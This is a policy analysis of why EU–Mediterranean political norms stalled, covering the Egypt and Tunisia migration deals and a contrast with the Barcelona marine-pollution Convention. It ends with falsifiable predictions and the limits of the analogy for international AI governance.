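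### The Egypt partnership of March 2024

Egypt was close to running out of foreign currency when von der Leyen and several European leaders went to Cairo on 17 March 2024. In the European Commission's *Joint Declaration on the Strategic and Comprehensive Partnership* (2024), the EU and Egypt agreed to cooperate on politics, the economy, trade, migration, security and training. The EU offered €7.4 billion for 2024 to 2027. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024), one aim of the funding was to avoid another migration crisis in Europe.

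Most of the money was cheap loans, which did have a political condition. Amnesty International compared the condition's wording with the EU's guidelines, which make respect for human rights and effective democratic mechanisms a precondition for such loans. The decision, as quoted by Amnesty International, required Egypt only to show that it "continues to make concrete and credible steps" towards them. The word "continues" implied that Egypt was already taking such steps.

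The European Parliament approved the larger part of the loans by 386 votes to 132. Céline Imart, the member who steered the proposal through, argued in the Parliament's *Parliament approves financial aid package for Egypt* that helping Egypt was also "looking after EU interests in an unstable region". The EU had paid out €3.5 billion of the €5 billion by the end of July 2026, according to the EEAS's *European Union disburses €1.5 billion to Egypt under Macro-Financial Assistance programme*. For each payment, the Commission found that Egypt had met every condition.

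The Commission's unpublished assessments were much less positive. *The show must go on* (2026), by the independent Egyptian news site Al Manassa, describes the one that accompanied the July payment. In it, Commission staff reported torture, enforced disappearances and arbitrary detention, and estimated that the Egyptian authorities had detained between 5,000 and 10,000 refugees and asylum seekers. Egypt denies making mass arrests.

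To show progress, the staff cited the release of 3,202 detainees, a new criminal procedure code and three family-law bills that parliament had not passed. They also compared Egypt's 13 executions in 2024 and 23 in 2025 with the 107 in 2020, which made the recent figures look like an improvement. But Sherif Azer, of the Egyptian Commission for Rights and Freedoms, noted that the figure for 2023 was 8, so executions had been rising for two years.

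Thirteen human rights organisations protested in the Egyptian Human Rights Forum's *Aid to Egypt will serve authoritarianism unless EU ensures compliance*. They quoted the Commission staff's assessment for the previous payment, which called for implementation "beyond statements of intent or legislative processes". The EU still has one payment of €1.5 billion to make, and Egypt's foreign minister hoped in July to receive it in the autumn, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Egypt expects €1.5B EU payment under support package* (2026).

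| Deal | Money | Purpose or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Tunisia | Up to €900 million in loans | IMF programme and economic policy conditions |
| Tunisia | €150 million in budget support | A reform agenda |
| Tunisia | €105 million | Migration control |
| Egypt | €5 billion in loans | Economic reforms, an IMF programme on track, and steps towards democracy and human rights |
| Egypt | €1.8 billion | Support for private investment |
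| Egypt | €600 million in grants | Includes €200 million for migration |

In both countries the EU took its economic conditions more seriously than its political ones. Tunisia could not receive the €900 million without the IMF's approval, even if it stopped migrant boats. The EU could evidently set strict conditions, so its loose political conditions look like a choice. It also paid money despite known abuses, as one would expect if security came first.

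But the EU had reasons other than migration to lend to Egypt. Shipping companies were avoiding the Suez Canal because of the war in Gaza, and this had cut Egypt's income. A default by a country of more than 100 million people would have hurt its poor first. European governments also valued Egypt's opposition to the displacement of Palestinians from Gaza. These were respectable reasons, but the EU could still have insisted that the police stop torturing people.

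The Pact for the Mediterranean continues the trend by keeping migration in its security pillar. A subject's place in a document affects which ministries attend the meetings, though it decides little by itself.

### What control of migration buys

Reverse leverage is the bargaining power a weaker state has over a stronger one because it controls something the stronger one urgently needs. Tunisia needs the EU's market far more than the EU needs Tunisia's, but in the summer of 2023 the Italian government could not easily replace the Tunisian coastguard. In Keohane and Nye's terms, Italy was the vulnerable side on that issue.

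Saied used this to his advantage. García Andrade and Frasca report that the EU first proposed a partnership on migration and smuggling, and that Tunisia successfully demanded money and cooperation in other fields too. Tunisia stated in the memorandum that it would control "its own borders only". It refused to accept other countries' nationals from Europe, whereas Turkey had agreed in 2016 to take back Syrians who had crossed its territory to Greece. That September Saied's government turned away a delegation from the European Parliament, and it later returned €60 million to the EU. In December the EU still agreed a €150 million programme for the Tunisian economy.

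Morocco has gone further. In May 2021, after Spain admitted the leader of Western Sahara's independence movement for hospital treatment, Moroccan guards stood aside while some 8,000 people crossed into the Spanish city of Ceuta in two days. Ten months later, Spain endorsed Morocco's autonomy plan for Western Sahara.

So migration gave weaker states real power, which they used to get money, diplomatic support and freedom from criticism, but it did not give them a say over common rules. Tunisia wanted easier visas and received promises that García Andrade and Frasca trace to existing schemes. It did not gain a vote on EU asylum law, and the EU did not reopen its farm quotas. A right to help draft the rules would have lasted, but this power works only while irregular migration remains a threat, so a government that ended it permanently would have nothing left to bargain with. Each government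 also bargains separately, which gives it little reason to build a common southern position. States that hold the minerals needed for AI chips may face similar limits.

The power belongs to whoever commands the coastguard, so Tunisian judges, journalists and opposition parties had none of it. The memorandum also made it harder for Europeans to criticise their government.

### The case for putting security first

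Security was one of the few subjects on which both sets of governments wanted the same thing. Arab governments had been asking Europe to act against militant exiles since well before 2001, and IEMed acknowledges that counter-terrorism brought the two sides closer. Cooperation against terrorism and irregular migration also lasted, while the free-trade area and the Charter came to nothing. If a partnership ought to reflect what its members want, security cooperation belonged in this one more than the democracy clauses did, since several members never meant to carry those out. However, according to the Elcano Royal Institute, southern officials often thought the Europeans talked too much about security, while the public associated terrorism more with poverty and unresolved wars.

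Defenders can also point to Libya. Italy paid Muammar Gaddafi to police the Libyan coast until rebels overthrew him in 2011 with NATO's help. The country then split between armed factions, and smugglers made it the main departure point for Europe and held migrants in camps notorious for torture. Europeans who feared that the fall of a regime would make things worse were sometimes right, and ministers had reason to be careful about Egypt, which had some fifteen times Libya's population.

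The Tunisian deal may also have saved lives by reducing drownings at sea. The New Arab's *EU migrant deal with Tunisia lacked transparency* reports that the deal got some of the credit for a marked drop in crossings. It is hard to say how much of the drop came from the deal, since departures also depend on smugglers, weather and conditions in other countries. Nobody keeps a comparable count of people who die in the desert after being turned back.

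The bargain's main weakness is that it may not reduce the migration it is meant to contain. The thirteen organisations reported that Egyptian police raids had pushed some refugees to leave for Libya and Europe. If many are leaving because of the raids, the EU is paying a government to hold back migrants while that government's police give them cause to leave.

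## Other explanations, and a Mediterranean agreement that did better

Explanations based on unequal power, weak conditionality and the priority given to security all attribute the stall to how the EU and the Southern partners dealt with each other. But conditions in the region might have stalled any partnership. The region had an unresolved territorial conflict, governments that depended on protected economies, and little trade between neighbours, and it went through several upheavals after 2000. If those conditions were enough to stall the norms, a better design would not have helped, and the Partnership has little to teach about other subjects.

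### The Arab-Israeli conflict

The conflict did most damage to work that required all the governments to meet. Syria and Lebanon stayed away from the Marseille meeting in 2000. War broke out in Gaza at the end of 2008, five months after the Paris summit that founded the Union for the Mediterranean, and Arab governments suspended the new body's meetings for months. In April 2010 the Union's ministers met in Barcelona to adopt a water strategy but failed to because they could not agree on whether to call the Palestinian territories "occupied".

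The conflict also harmed each country internally. *The Triple Logic of the European–Mediterranean Partnership* (Solingen, 2003) quotes a 1994 analysis by Riad Al Khouri, who estimated that defence took more than 30 per cent of the Jordanian government's spending and expected few foreign investors to come while the conflict lasted. The EU's reputation suffered as well. Pierini describes Arab publics who resented the EU for having so little influence over the conflict, and who saw it cooperate with repressive governments after promoting fundamental rights in 1995.

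If the conflict was the main cause, the norms should have spread faster when it was quiet. The best quiet period lasted only sixteen months, from Ehud Barak's election as Israeli prime minister in May 1999 to the second Palestinian uprising. Peace talks resumed, but the officials drafting the Charter for Peace and Stability spent much of that time arguing over concepts. This is only weak evidence against the conflict as an explanation, because the Arab governments had said they were waiting for a final peace.

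Countries far from the Arab-Israeli conflict offer a better test of whether it held back reform. Rabat is almost 4,000 kilometres from Jerusalem, and Morocco's agreement with the EU was bilateral, so a dispute between Israel and Syria could not hold up its promises on human rights. Morocco did make some progress. Solingen notes its tolerance of the press and of associations, and a government led by the traditional opposition in the late 1990s. But King Hassan II had appointed that government, and the palace kept control of the army and the interior ministry. Tunisia is also far from the fighting, yet Ben Ali won the October 1999 election with nearly 100 per cent of the vote. Algeria's civil war was a domestic struggle over who would rule the country.

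The conflict therefore explains the missing regional texts much better than it explains rigged elections or obedient courts. Solingen calls it an important variable, "although clearly not the only barrier". Morocco and Algeria also have their own dispute over Western Sahara. Their land border has been closed since 1994, and Algeria broke off diplomatic relations in 2021.

### Rulers who would lose from openness

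Solingen's own explanation starts with the people who keep a government in power. Some governments depend on what Solingen calls "internationalizing" coalitions, made up of exporters, bankers and others who gain from foreign trade and investment. Others depend on "backlash" coalitions of people who would lose from them, such as the managers of state companies, protected manufacturers and the armed forces. Many governments depend on a mix of both.

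These domestic interests then shape foreign policy. A government that needs foreign investors has reason to settle disputes with its neighbours and keep its army small, because wars frighten investors and armies cost money. A government that depends on state factories and a large army gains from having an enemy, since the threat justifies both. In Syria, Solingen argues, peace combined with economic reform would have left the vast security apparatus without a reason to exist. That would explain why Syria kept itself and Lebanon, which it then controlled, out of most of the peace initiatives.

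On this view, regional institutions matter less than who governs the member states. Argentina and Brazil belonged to many Latin American institutions for decades while competing over nuclear technology, and Solingen attributes their later cooperation to a change in the ruling coalitions. Once enough neighbours are internationalizers, the remaining closed governments come under pressure to follow, as Vietnam did among the more open economies of south-east Asia. The southern Mediterranean never had enough internationalizers to create that pressure.

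The evidence fits fairly well. Jordan, Morocco, Turkey, Egypt and Tunisia strongly supported the peace process of the 1990s, and most of them had opened their economies further than Syria had. Tunisia cut its highest tariff from 220 to 43 per cent in the early 1990s. In Tunisia and Morocco the state employed about a quarter of workers outside farming, a far smaller share than in most of the region. Egypt fits less well, because Solingen also describes it as a model of slow reform. It had made peace with Israel in 1979 and received large amounts of American aid for doing so, which probably explains its support better than its exporters do.

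Democracy is a bigger problem for the argument. Ben Ali's Tunisia had one of the most open economies in the group but some of the least free elections. Solingen treats democracy as a separate matter and describes rulers who could not decide whether to democratize, on the theory that this would help them defeat the opponents of economic reform, or to follow the East Asian example of growth under authoritarian rule. The coalition argument can therefore explain why Tunisia was the first Southern partner to sign an association agreement and why Syria never concluded one, but it does not explain why the agreement failed to make Tunisian courts more independent.

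An analyst can also easily reason in a circle, calling a government "backlash" because it refuses to cooperate and then using that label to explain the refusal. Solingen avoids this where she can identify who was in the coalition, as with Syria's public-sector managers, but she admits that pure types are hard to find.

Much of the argument is compatible with the external incentives model, since Solingen's account of coalitions shows what makes complying politically difficult at home. The EU could also have influenced those coalitions. A Moroccan tomato grower with free access to European supermarkets would have had reason to support openness, but the EU's farm barriers made such supporters fewer and poorer. Solingen calls the EU's farm policy self-defeating in this respect, though she thinks southern governments would be wrong to delay their own reforms until it changes.

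### Neighbours who hardly traded

In 1998 the countries of the Middle East and North Africa sent only about 8 per cent of their exports to one another, according to figures Solingen cites. Such weak trade ties could have stalled the norms by leaving the Southern partners with little practice in making rules together and no common draft to offer as an alternative to the EU's.

Some critics blame the EU's hub-and-spoke agreements for the lack of integration among Arab states. Solingen replies that these states had repeatedly tried to integrate and had never got far, so the EU had little progress to interrupt. The Arab League had discussed integration for decades without removing the barriers between its members. The Arab Maghreb Union, which five north-west African states founded in 1989, has not held a summit since 1994. East Asia also shows that trade with outsiders need not prevent trade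 with neighbours.

Weak integration helps explain why the region-wide free-trade area never appeared, but a government can stop its police from torturing people without integrating with its neighbours. Weak integration also looks more like a symptom than a cause, since much of it comes from the closed economies that Solingen describes and from quarrels such as the one over Western Sahara.

### Shocks and rival powers

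The American-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003 divided the EU's governments. Solingen, who finished her article just before the war and added a postscript during it, thought the EU would have to restore its own unity before it could repair relations with the south. After the uprisings of 2011, Pierini writes, free elections in Tunisia, Egypt and Libya produced religiously conservative governments whose values bore little resemblance to the shared values of 1995. In 2014 the Islamic State declared a caliphate in Syria and Iraq that rejected every premise of the Barcelona Process.

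Other powers were also becoming more active. Gulf monarchies outbid the EU in Egypt in 2013, Russia sent its air force to rescue Assad in 2015, and China offered loans and ports through its Belt and Road programme. Capsaskis and Fatsea, in *The European Union's Pact for the Mediterranean*, worry that the EU will be "a spectator in its own neighbourhood" while others promote competing trade corridors, including a planned route from India to Europe through the Middle East.

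Most of this happened too late to be the original cause. The ministers had put off the Charter by November 2000, and Ben Ali's 1999 election came before any of these events. The shocks better explain why nobody revived the norms later. A government that can borrow from Abu Dhabi or Beijing values the EU's offer less, while the domestic drawbacks of complying stay the same.

### A treaty about the sea

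The same governments had already reached an agreement that worked better. In February 1976, almost twenty years before the Barcelona Declaration, Mediterranean governments met in Barcelona and adopted the Barcelona Convention, a treaty on marine pollution. The Convention is separate from the Barcelona Process, although the EU later decided to put some of its Mediterranean clean-up money into projects that the Convention's members had identified. The Convention gave legal force to the Mediterranean Action Plan, which sixteen coastal states had agreed in 1975 under the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP).

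The Convention contains mostly general duties. Seven protocols set out the details, each on one subject, such as dumping from ships, oil emergencies or pollution from land. A government can ratify one protocol without ratifying another. The Convention's members are now 21 Mediterranean countries and the EU.

The Convention's members include all the region's adversaries. Israel and Egypt both joined before they made peace in 1979. The members met in November 1997, seven months after the Partnership's ministers had failed to agree at Malta. UNEP's record lists accredited delegations from Israel, Algeria, Egypt, Morocco and Tunisia, as well as Libya, which the EU had kept out of the Partnership. Syria and Lebanon are missing from the list, so not every member attended.

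The latest meeting, in Cairo in December 2025, followed two years of war in Gaza and heavy fighting between Israel and Hezbollah in Lebanon. IISD, a research institute that covers environmental negotiations, reports in *24th Meeting of the Contracting Parties to the Barcelona Convention (COP 24)* (2025) that 19 of the 22 members attended and that both Israel and Lebanon spoke. Turkey had cut off trade with Israel the year before, and Israel had reservations about the budget of a new climate centre in Turkey and about how the members had created it. Israel eventually dropped its objection, and the centre got its mandate.

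The conflict, the closed economies, the weak trade between neighbours and the gap in wealth between France and Egypt were all present in this case too. They did not rule out cooperation altogether, but they may have ruled it out on certain subjects.

### Haas and the scientists

The best-known explanation of the Convention's success comes from the American political scientist Peter Haas. In *Do regimes matter?* (Haas, 1989) and the book *Saving the Mediterranean*, he argued that the Action Plan worked by giving power to an "epistemic community", a network of experts, usually in several countries, who agree on what causes a problem and what governments should do about it.

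When the process began in the early 1970s, people could see oil and smell sewage on Mediterranean beaches, but scientists had not agreed on where the pollution came from. *Distinguishing Between Institutional and Environmental Effectiveness in International Environmental Agreements* (Kütting, 2000) notes that the region had almost no marine science. Its few laboratories measured pollution in different ways. Several southern governments also suspected that pollution control was a rich country's concern that would slow their industry.

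UNEP responded with a monitoring programme called MED POL. At first, UNEP and other UN agencies paid for it alone. From 1976 to 1980 the programme set up research centres and trained scientists, especially in the poorer countries, and taught them common methods so that a reading from Alexandria could be compared with one from Marseille. Ministers needed these scientists' advice on pollution. Some of the scientists moved into government posts, and they could point to colleagues abroad who had reached the same conclusions. Haas found that they turned their governments towards new goals, brought national policies closer together and pressed for stronger common rules.

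His main evidence was that governments did more to comply with the Plan, and supported it more strongly, where these experts had gained influence. Algeria is the most striking case, because its leaders had been openly sceptical of environmental protection and later came to support the Plan. This comparison between countries is better evidence than the treaty's overall success, since every member faced the same treaty but only some had influential scientists. However, governments that already cared about pollution might have been readier to hire marine scientists, so the scientists' influence may have been partly a result of that concern.

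Politics also affected the scientists' work. Haas himself reported that France, a major funder of MED POL, blocked money for studies that might have weakened its position in the talks on land-based pollution. Only two of the 13 projects agreed by 1976 were finished. A rich state could thus decide which questions the scientists studied together, much as the EU could decide which subjects the Partnership would negotiate.

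Still, the scheme did what contact through the Partnership mostly failed to do. EuroMeSCo, the Partnership's network of foreign policy institutes, gave researchers a place to talk. But their governments could run their armies without them, whereas a ministry deciding where to build a sewage outfall needs someone who can measure the water.

### Did the sea get cleaner?

*Mediterranean Sea Becoming Cleaner*, an optimistic early report from 1986, described new water and sewage networks for 181 Spanish coastal communities, although UNEP's senior marine scientist in the region was disappointed by how slowly governments acted.

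Kütting criticises scholars such as Haas for asking whether governments cooperated and changed their behaviour, when the purpose of the treaty was a cleaner sea. She argues that the Plan succeeded politically without improving the environment, and she bases this largely on gaps in the rules. The first protocols covered the deliberate dumping of waste and accidental oil spills, but not the oil that tankers routinely released when loading and unloading, although oil was the negotiators' main worry. The 1980 protocol on pollution from land listed harmful substances but set no emission limits or phase-out dates. Its drafters took the list from European legislation and an agreement on the north-east Atlantic, and drew little on MED POL's own research.

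Costa's *Environmental Cooperation in the Mediterranean* gives a slightly more favourable account, in which the Plan did rather well until about 1990 and then lost momentum. Only 69 per cent of the region's 600 or so coastal cities with more than 10,000 people had a sewage treatment plant, and the plants were often in poor condition. Ships' routine operations put some 250,000 tonnes of oil into the sea each year. Costa attributes this mostly to governments that made commitments without budgets or serious policies. The cooperating officials formed narrow circles and seldom reached the people who made the important decisions.

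That limits Haas's account to the Plan's early life. In *Is science the driving force in the operation of environmental regimes?* (2008), Frantzi and Lovett tested his account using pollution data, the Plan's documents and interviews with scientists, and concluded that expert networks explain how the Plan came about but not how it later operated. In *Still Saving the Mediterranean*, Balsiger, Cugusi and VanDeveer reassessed Haas's theory forty years after the cooperation began and found it still highly relevant.

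Recent measurements are mixed. The Plan's secretariat, UNEP/MAP, reports in *The 2023 Mediterranean Quality Status Report and a Renewed Ecosystem Approach Policy* that metal pollution fell in parts of the waters near Athens between 1999 and 2018 because of enforcement and better technology at large polluters. Haifa Bay has improved vastly but still contains mercury from old industrial waste, and the seabed off Beirut is contaminated with mercury and cadmium. Almost fifty years after MED POL began, there were no data for assessing metals in the sediment of the southern Levantine Sea, which Egypt borders. IISD reports that the Mediterranean also receives more than 200,000 tons of plastic a year.

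Continuing pollution is weaker evidence of failure than it looks, because the pressure on the sea grew greatly. The population of the Mediterranean countries rose by 41 per cent between 1990 and 2021, and the number of foreign tourists went from about 58 million in 1970 to 408 million in 2019. The water might well be dirtier if the Convention had never existed, but there is no way to observe what would have happened. Kütting is right that cooperation is only a means to an end, but it is the relevant result for the narrower question of whether governments in this region can adopt common rules.

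By that measure the Convention did far better than the Partnership's political agenda. Its members wrote their promises into binding protocols, and several governments enacted them. In 2021 they agreed to ask the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, to make the whole Mediterranean a low-sulphur zone. The agency did so, and since May 2025 ships there have had to burn much cleaner fuel or filter their exhaust. Members have been less consistent in routine practice. The Convention requires them to report on implementation, but the chair of its compliance committee told the Cairo meeting that few governments were doing so.

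### What could account for the difference

| Feature | Barcelona Convention and Action Plan | Euro-Mediterranean Partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Marine pollution, later also coasts and wildlife | Political reform, security, trade, migration and culture |
| Threat to rulers | Slight, since the costs fall on cities and industry | Serious, where it meant free elections or independent courts |
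| Sponsor | A UN agency with no market or border to protect | The EU, which had both |
| Who paid | UN agencies at first, then the members, with extra money from richer ones | Mainly the EU |
| Who measured | Scientists in each country, using common methods | The European Commission, which graded its partners |
| Legal form | A treaty with separate protocols | A broad declaration, plus a treaty between the EU and most partners |

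Comparing two agreements that differ in six ways cannot show which difference mattered. The table is consistent with both the view that the subject decided everything and the view that the UN's sponsorship explains the outcome. The choice of cases also favours the Convention, which scholars studied closely partly because it was unusually successful. But each agreement did better on some subjects than on others, and those differences help rule out some explanations.

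How much a measure burdens powerful interests seems to matter most. The Partnership's programmes on statistics and heritage worked even though the EU sponsored and paid for them, so EU sponsorship did not always lead to failure. Progress under the Convention slowed when it affected powerful interests. Its protocol on offshore drilling took nearly ten years to negotiate, with the oil industry heavily involved, and another seventeen to come into force, whereas the first protocols had come into force within two to four years. At Cairo in 2025, the members removed wording on the full life cycle of plastics, which would have covered the firms that make them.

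The amount of money is unlikely to explain the difference. In the late 2000s the EU was setting aside about €825 million a year for its Southern partners. The Action Plan has never had a large budget, and its total for 2026 and 2027 is €37.6 million, less than €19 million a year. How the money was used may have mattered more, since training a chemist in Tunis gives someone a career interest in the subject, which general support for a government's budget does not.

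The EU also sponsored a project on pollution. At their 2005 summit, the Partnership's leaders promised to clean up the Mediterranean by 2020. Costa reports that the EU earmarked only €33 million for this from 2007 to 2010, and that experts in a regional survey ranked pollution thirteenth of fourteen subjects for progress, so an easy subject was evidently not enough. But the project relied on the Convention's experts and lists of sites, and the Convention was also losing momentum by then, so we can't use this case to separate the effect of EU sponsorship from that of a general loss of interest.

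The remaining explanation is measurement. When a country's own scientists take the readings, its government cannot dismiss bad results as foreign interference as easily as it could a report from Brussels. Haas's comparison of countries supports this for the 1970s and 1980s. But the arrangement depended on the subject. Ben Ali's government could let a UN agency train marine chemists because a high mercury reading would not bring it down, whereas it harassed Tunisians who documented torture. Local measurement may therefore work only where rulers can tolerate the results, and two cases are too few to show whether it would have helped with anything more dangerous to them than pollution.

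## Predictions for AI governance, and the limits of the comparison

If an AI agreement is never carried out, unequal power, weak conditions, security interests or a feud between large members could each explain the failure. The Mediterranean explanations are therefore useful for AI only if each leads to a different prediction that could turn out to be false.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison between the 1995 Partnership and AI governance. Writers on AI usually look for lessons in nuclear technology, and Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that do so in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, also considered the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. The closest work to such a comparison is Pericàs Riera (2026), *EU–Arab Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence*, which treats the Pact for the Mediterranean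 as a mandate for joint work on AI but does not discuss why the earlier frameworks stalled. It even argues that sustained engagement "has value in itself", which is close to the theory behind the Barcelona Process. ECDPM's *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules* proposes a joint African Union and EU framework built on shared ethical principles, which also resembles the 1995 design. The predictions below are therefore this report's own inferences from the Mediterranean record, and no other research directly supports them.

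### Five predictions

| Explanation of the stall | Prediction for AI | Sign that would confirm it | Sign that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal power | States without frontier AI attend and sign but do not shape the texts, even with equal seats | Drafts hardly change after Southern governments object | A Southern proposal that the leading AI states resisted survives into a text they accept |
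| Conditionality | Access to chips changes a government's conduct only where the reward is large, near, credible and evenly applied | Governments sign the conditions but change little where they expect to get the chips anyway | A government makes a costly change for a small or doubtful reward |
| Priority given to security | Suppliers excuse strategically useful partners from the norms | Two states break the same rule and only the less useful one loses access | A useful partner loses access for breaking a norm |
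| Conflict between members | Rivalry between the United States and China freezes any forum that needs both | Work stops when their relations worsen and resumes when they improve | The two carry out a common rule while relations are bad |
| The pollution treaty's success | Shared testing capacity achieves more than declared values | Countries that train their own testers follow the rules better than similar countries that do not | Countries with testers ignore the results, or do no better than the others |

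The best way to test the prediction about unequal power would be to compare successive drafts of an agreement, with a record of who asked for each change and who resisted it. Attendance lists and signatures cannot test it, because a weak state may attend and sign whether or not anyone listens to it. A new paragraph on training for developing countries would be weak evidence of their influence, since the leading AI states lose nothing by accepting it.

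The starting point of AI governance looks like that of the Partnership, where a European design existed before the joint work began. According to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the G7 and the OECD, two clubs of mostly rich countries, took a pioneering role in discussing AI. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, cites a 2024 UN count in which only the G7's members had joined all of the seven most important AI initiatives, while a hundred other states had joined none.

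*Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome* (2023) gives a reason the prediction might fail. Excluding countries whose people will have to live with advanced AI could anger many citizens of the Global North, including large immigrant communities. But France had large Algerian, Moroccan and Tunisian communities throughout the Partnership and still defended the EU's barriers to farm imports.

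A minor concession in return for a small reward would not refute the prediction about conditionality. A condition's credibility depends partly on whether the supplier can tell who has complied. Suppose, using invented figures, that a supplier delivers chips to compliant governments 90 per cent of the time, catches 30 per cent of cheats, and treats the rest as compliant. A government that cheats then gets its chips 63 per cent of the time, so complying improves its chances by only 27 points. If it values the chips at 100, it will reject any condition whose burden it rates above 27. If the supplier caught 90 per cent of cheats, that limit would rise to 81. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that international proposals depend on tools, such as meters built into chips, that are not yet good enough for governments to rely on.

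The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a model for conditional access. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections, and in return the nuclear powers promised to share peaceful technology and pursue disarmament. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) discusses proposals to copy this bargain for AI, but raises concerns about controls that the Global South "can use but cannot govern". India's case is a warning about the model. India never signed the treaty and had tested nuclear bombs, but in 2008 the main nuclear exporters exempted it from their restrictions after lobbying by the United States, which wanted closer ties. A similar exemption for a useful chip customer would confirm the prediction about security.

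Security concerns may work differently with chips, however. They made the EU lenient in the Mediterranean because Europe needed the coastguards there, but a chip supplier that fears misuse can refuse to sell. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that states in the Global South experience such limits as "enforced technological underdevelopment". Testing the prediction therefore requires comparing how suppliers treat friendly and unfriendly governments that have behaved in the same way, since leniency or strictness alone would prove little.

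The prediction about rivalry applies mainly to forums that decide security questions by consensus. The Arab-Israeli conflict blocked the Charter for Peace and Stability but left the pollution treaty working, and technical work on AI might likewise continue despite political conflict. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also fits the prediction poorly, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on it in 1968, during the Vietnam War. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, think the superpowers could agree only once each was vulnerable to the other and both gained from keeping nuclear weapons from spreading. If the United States and China came to see AI in the same way, the prediction about rivalry would fail, and the one about unequal power might come true, with two states writing the rules for everyone else.

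The AI equivalent of MED POL, the pollution-monitoring programme, would be a network of national institutes that test models by common methods, so that officials could compare a result from Nairobi with one from London. Researchers could compare countries as Haas did, but they would have to record each government's views on AI beforehand, since governments already worried about AI may be more likely to hire testers.

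### What one stalled case can show

Scholars who study how officials reason from history are mostly unimpressed by how they do it. Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) examined the American decisions of 1965 to fight in Vietnam. Mumford (2015), in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, quotes Khong's list of what analogies do for policymakers, which is to help them define a situation, see what is at stake, find possible responses, and judge whether each would succeed, whether it is right and what dangers it carries. For Lyndon Johnson's advisers, the main analogy was the Korean War. It suggested that American troops could save South Vietnam, and that attacking North Vietnam too hard might bring in China.

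But people tend to choose an analogy for its surface similarities. Robert Jervis, another political scientist whom Mumford quotes, wrote that "people pay more attention to what has happened than to why it happened". The Partnership has this surface appeal as an analogy for AI governance, since in both cases rich states write principles and ask poorer ones to sign.

*A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) summarises remedies that Richard Neustadt and Ernest May of Harvard suggested in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Officials should separate what they know from what is unclear and what they presume, then list likenesses and differences between the two situations. May wanted more discussion if they could not find at least three of each. Officials should also ask what new evidence would change their minds, which is known as "Alexander's question" after a doctor at a 1976 meeting on swine flu vaccination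 in the United States. The refuting signs in the table are answers to that question.

*Another Munich crisis* (The Strategist, 2025) points out that anyone who uses an analogy makes definite claims about causes. Anyone who expects AI forums to stall as the Partnership did is claiming that something common to both, and not the war over Palestine, caused the stall. That claim is fairly strong for domestic reform in Morocco or Tunisia but much weaker for the Charter.

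One case can disprove a general rule. Southern governments had equal chairs in the Union for the Mediterranean without gaining equal influence, and thirty years of regular contact did not produce common political norms. Flyvbjerg (2006) goes further in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research*, rejecting the common view that it is impossible to generalise from a single case.

The Partnership cannot show how often such projects stall, or what would have happened if the EU had opened its farm markets. Hatz records the same complaints about lessons from nuclear history, which is a single case with no alternative history to compare it with. The Mediterranean evidence is somewhat better because it covers twelve partners and many subjects, with a pollution treaty for comparison. But all twelve partners dealt with the EU, so their record is little guide to how another sponsor would have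 done. Starting from a failure also encourages pessimism, and someone who had started from the EU's eastern enlargement would probably have made more optimistic predictions.

Mumford thinks prediction is too strong a test of history's usefulness, and that the past mostly supplies perspective. These predictions should therefore be treated as tentative, but they are still worth making because a failed prediction would show where the comparison misleads.

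### Where the cases differ

The most important difference is probably that governments seeking AI today have China as a second supplier, whereas in 1995 most Southern partners had no other rich market nearby. Chinese companies often publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) reports more than 150,000 modified versions of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the leading site for sharing models, against 83,000 of Google's models. African developers mostly choose by cost and fit. The developer of Sunflower, a Ugandan language model, built it on Qwen but used Google's Gemma for newer work because the smaller Gemma models needed less compute and could run on phones. *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (Dhanani, 2026) adds India and the Gulf states to the list of suppliers.

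These countries therefore have a better outside option than Tunisia had, meaning they can obtain more if they refuse the deal on offer. This weakens the prediction about unequal power, at least for countries that want to use AI rather than build it. It should also make conditions harder to enforce, as Gulf money did in Egypt in 2013. It strengthens the prediction about security, because a supplier that fears losing a partner to its rival has more reason to overlook a broken rule. Rivalry might also produce two sets of rules instead of one frozen forum. According to *Why China's AI vision is winning the Global South* (2026), published by the Chinese state outlet China.org.cn, 29 states signed an agreement in July 2026 to found a new AI cooperation organisation.

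Being able to choose between two suppliers does not give a country a role in drafting the rules. Global Times' *China provides practical pathway for Global South countries to seize opportunities* (2026) reports that Essam Sharaf, a former Egyptian prime minister, warned at a forum in Cairo that AI could deepen dependence on outside software, data and computing power. Others at the forum praised China's offer.

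Private companies hold much of what the Global South wants from AI. The EU could promise a tariff cut and then make it, but a government usually cannot hand over a company's model. Chesterman notes that a small number of firms decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, the members of the UN made commitments about their own laws but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights. Company control strengthens the prediction about unequal power, since a delegate could persuade other governments and find that the decision belonged to a company. It weakens the prediction about shared testing, because a chemist in Alexandria could sample seawater without asking anybody, but a tester in Nairobi needs a company's permission to examine a closed model properly. The prediction about conditionality is less affected,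 since governments still control chip exports.

AI safety rules threaten rulers much less than free elections do. A king can require companies to report AI accidents without giving up power, so a modest reward might be enough to persuade rulers to adopt such rules. The prediction about testing is also more likely to hold, because rulers can tolerate the results. The exception is surveillance, where the Mediterranean pattern would probably return. The EU largely bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, while Dubai's police use it routinely. Pericàs Riera reports that Riyadh has put more than 1,600 cameras in its parks, to detect "unauthorized gatherings" among other things.

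The Council of Europe's *Advancing data protection and AI governance in the Southern Mediterranean region* describes a conference, held under a joint programme with the EU, on helping the region's countries follow international standards. The region and main sponsor are the same as in 1995, but the subject is less dangerous to rulers than human rights. If those governments enact and apply AI rules after ignoring the human rights clauses, the subject probably mattered more to compliance than the sponsor did.

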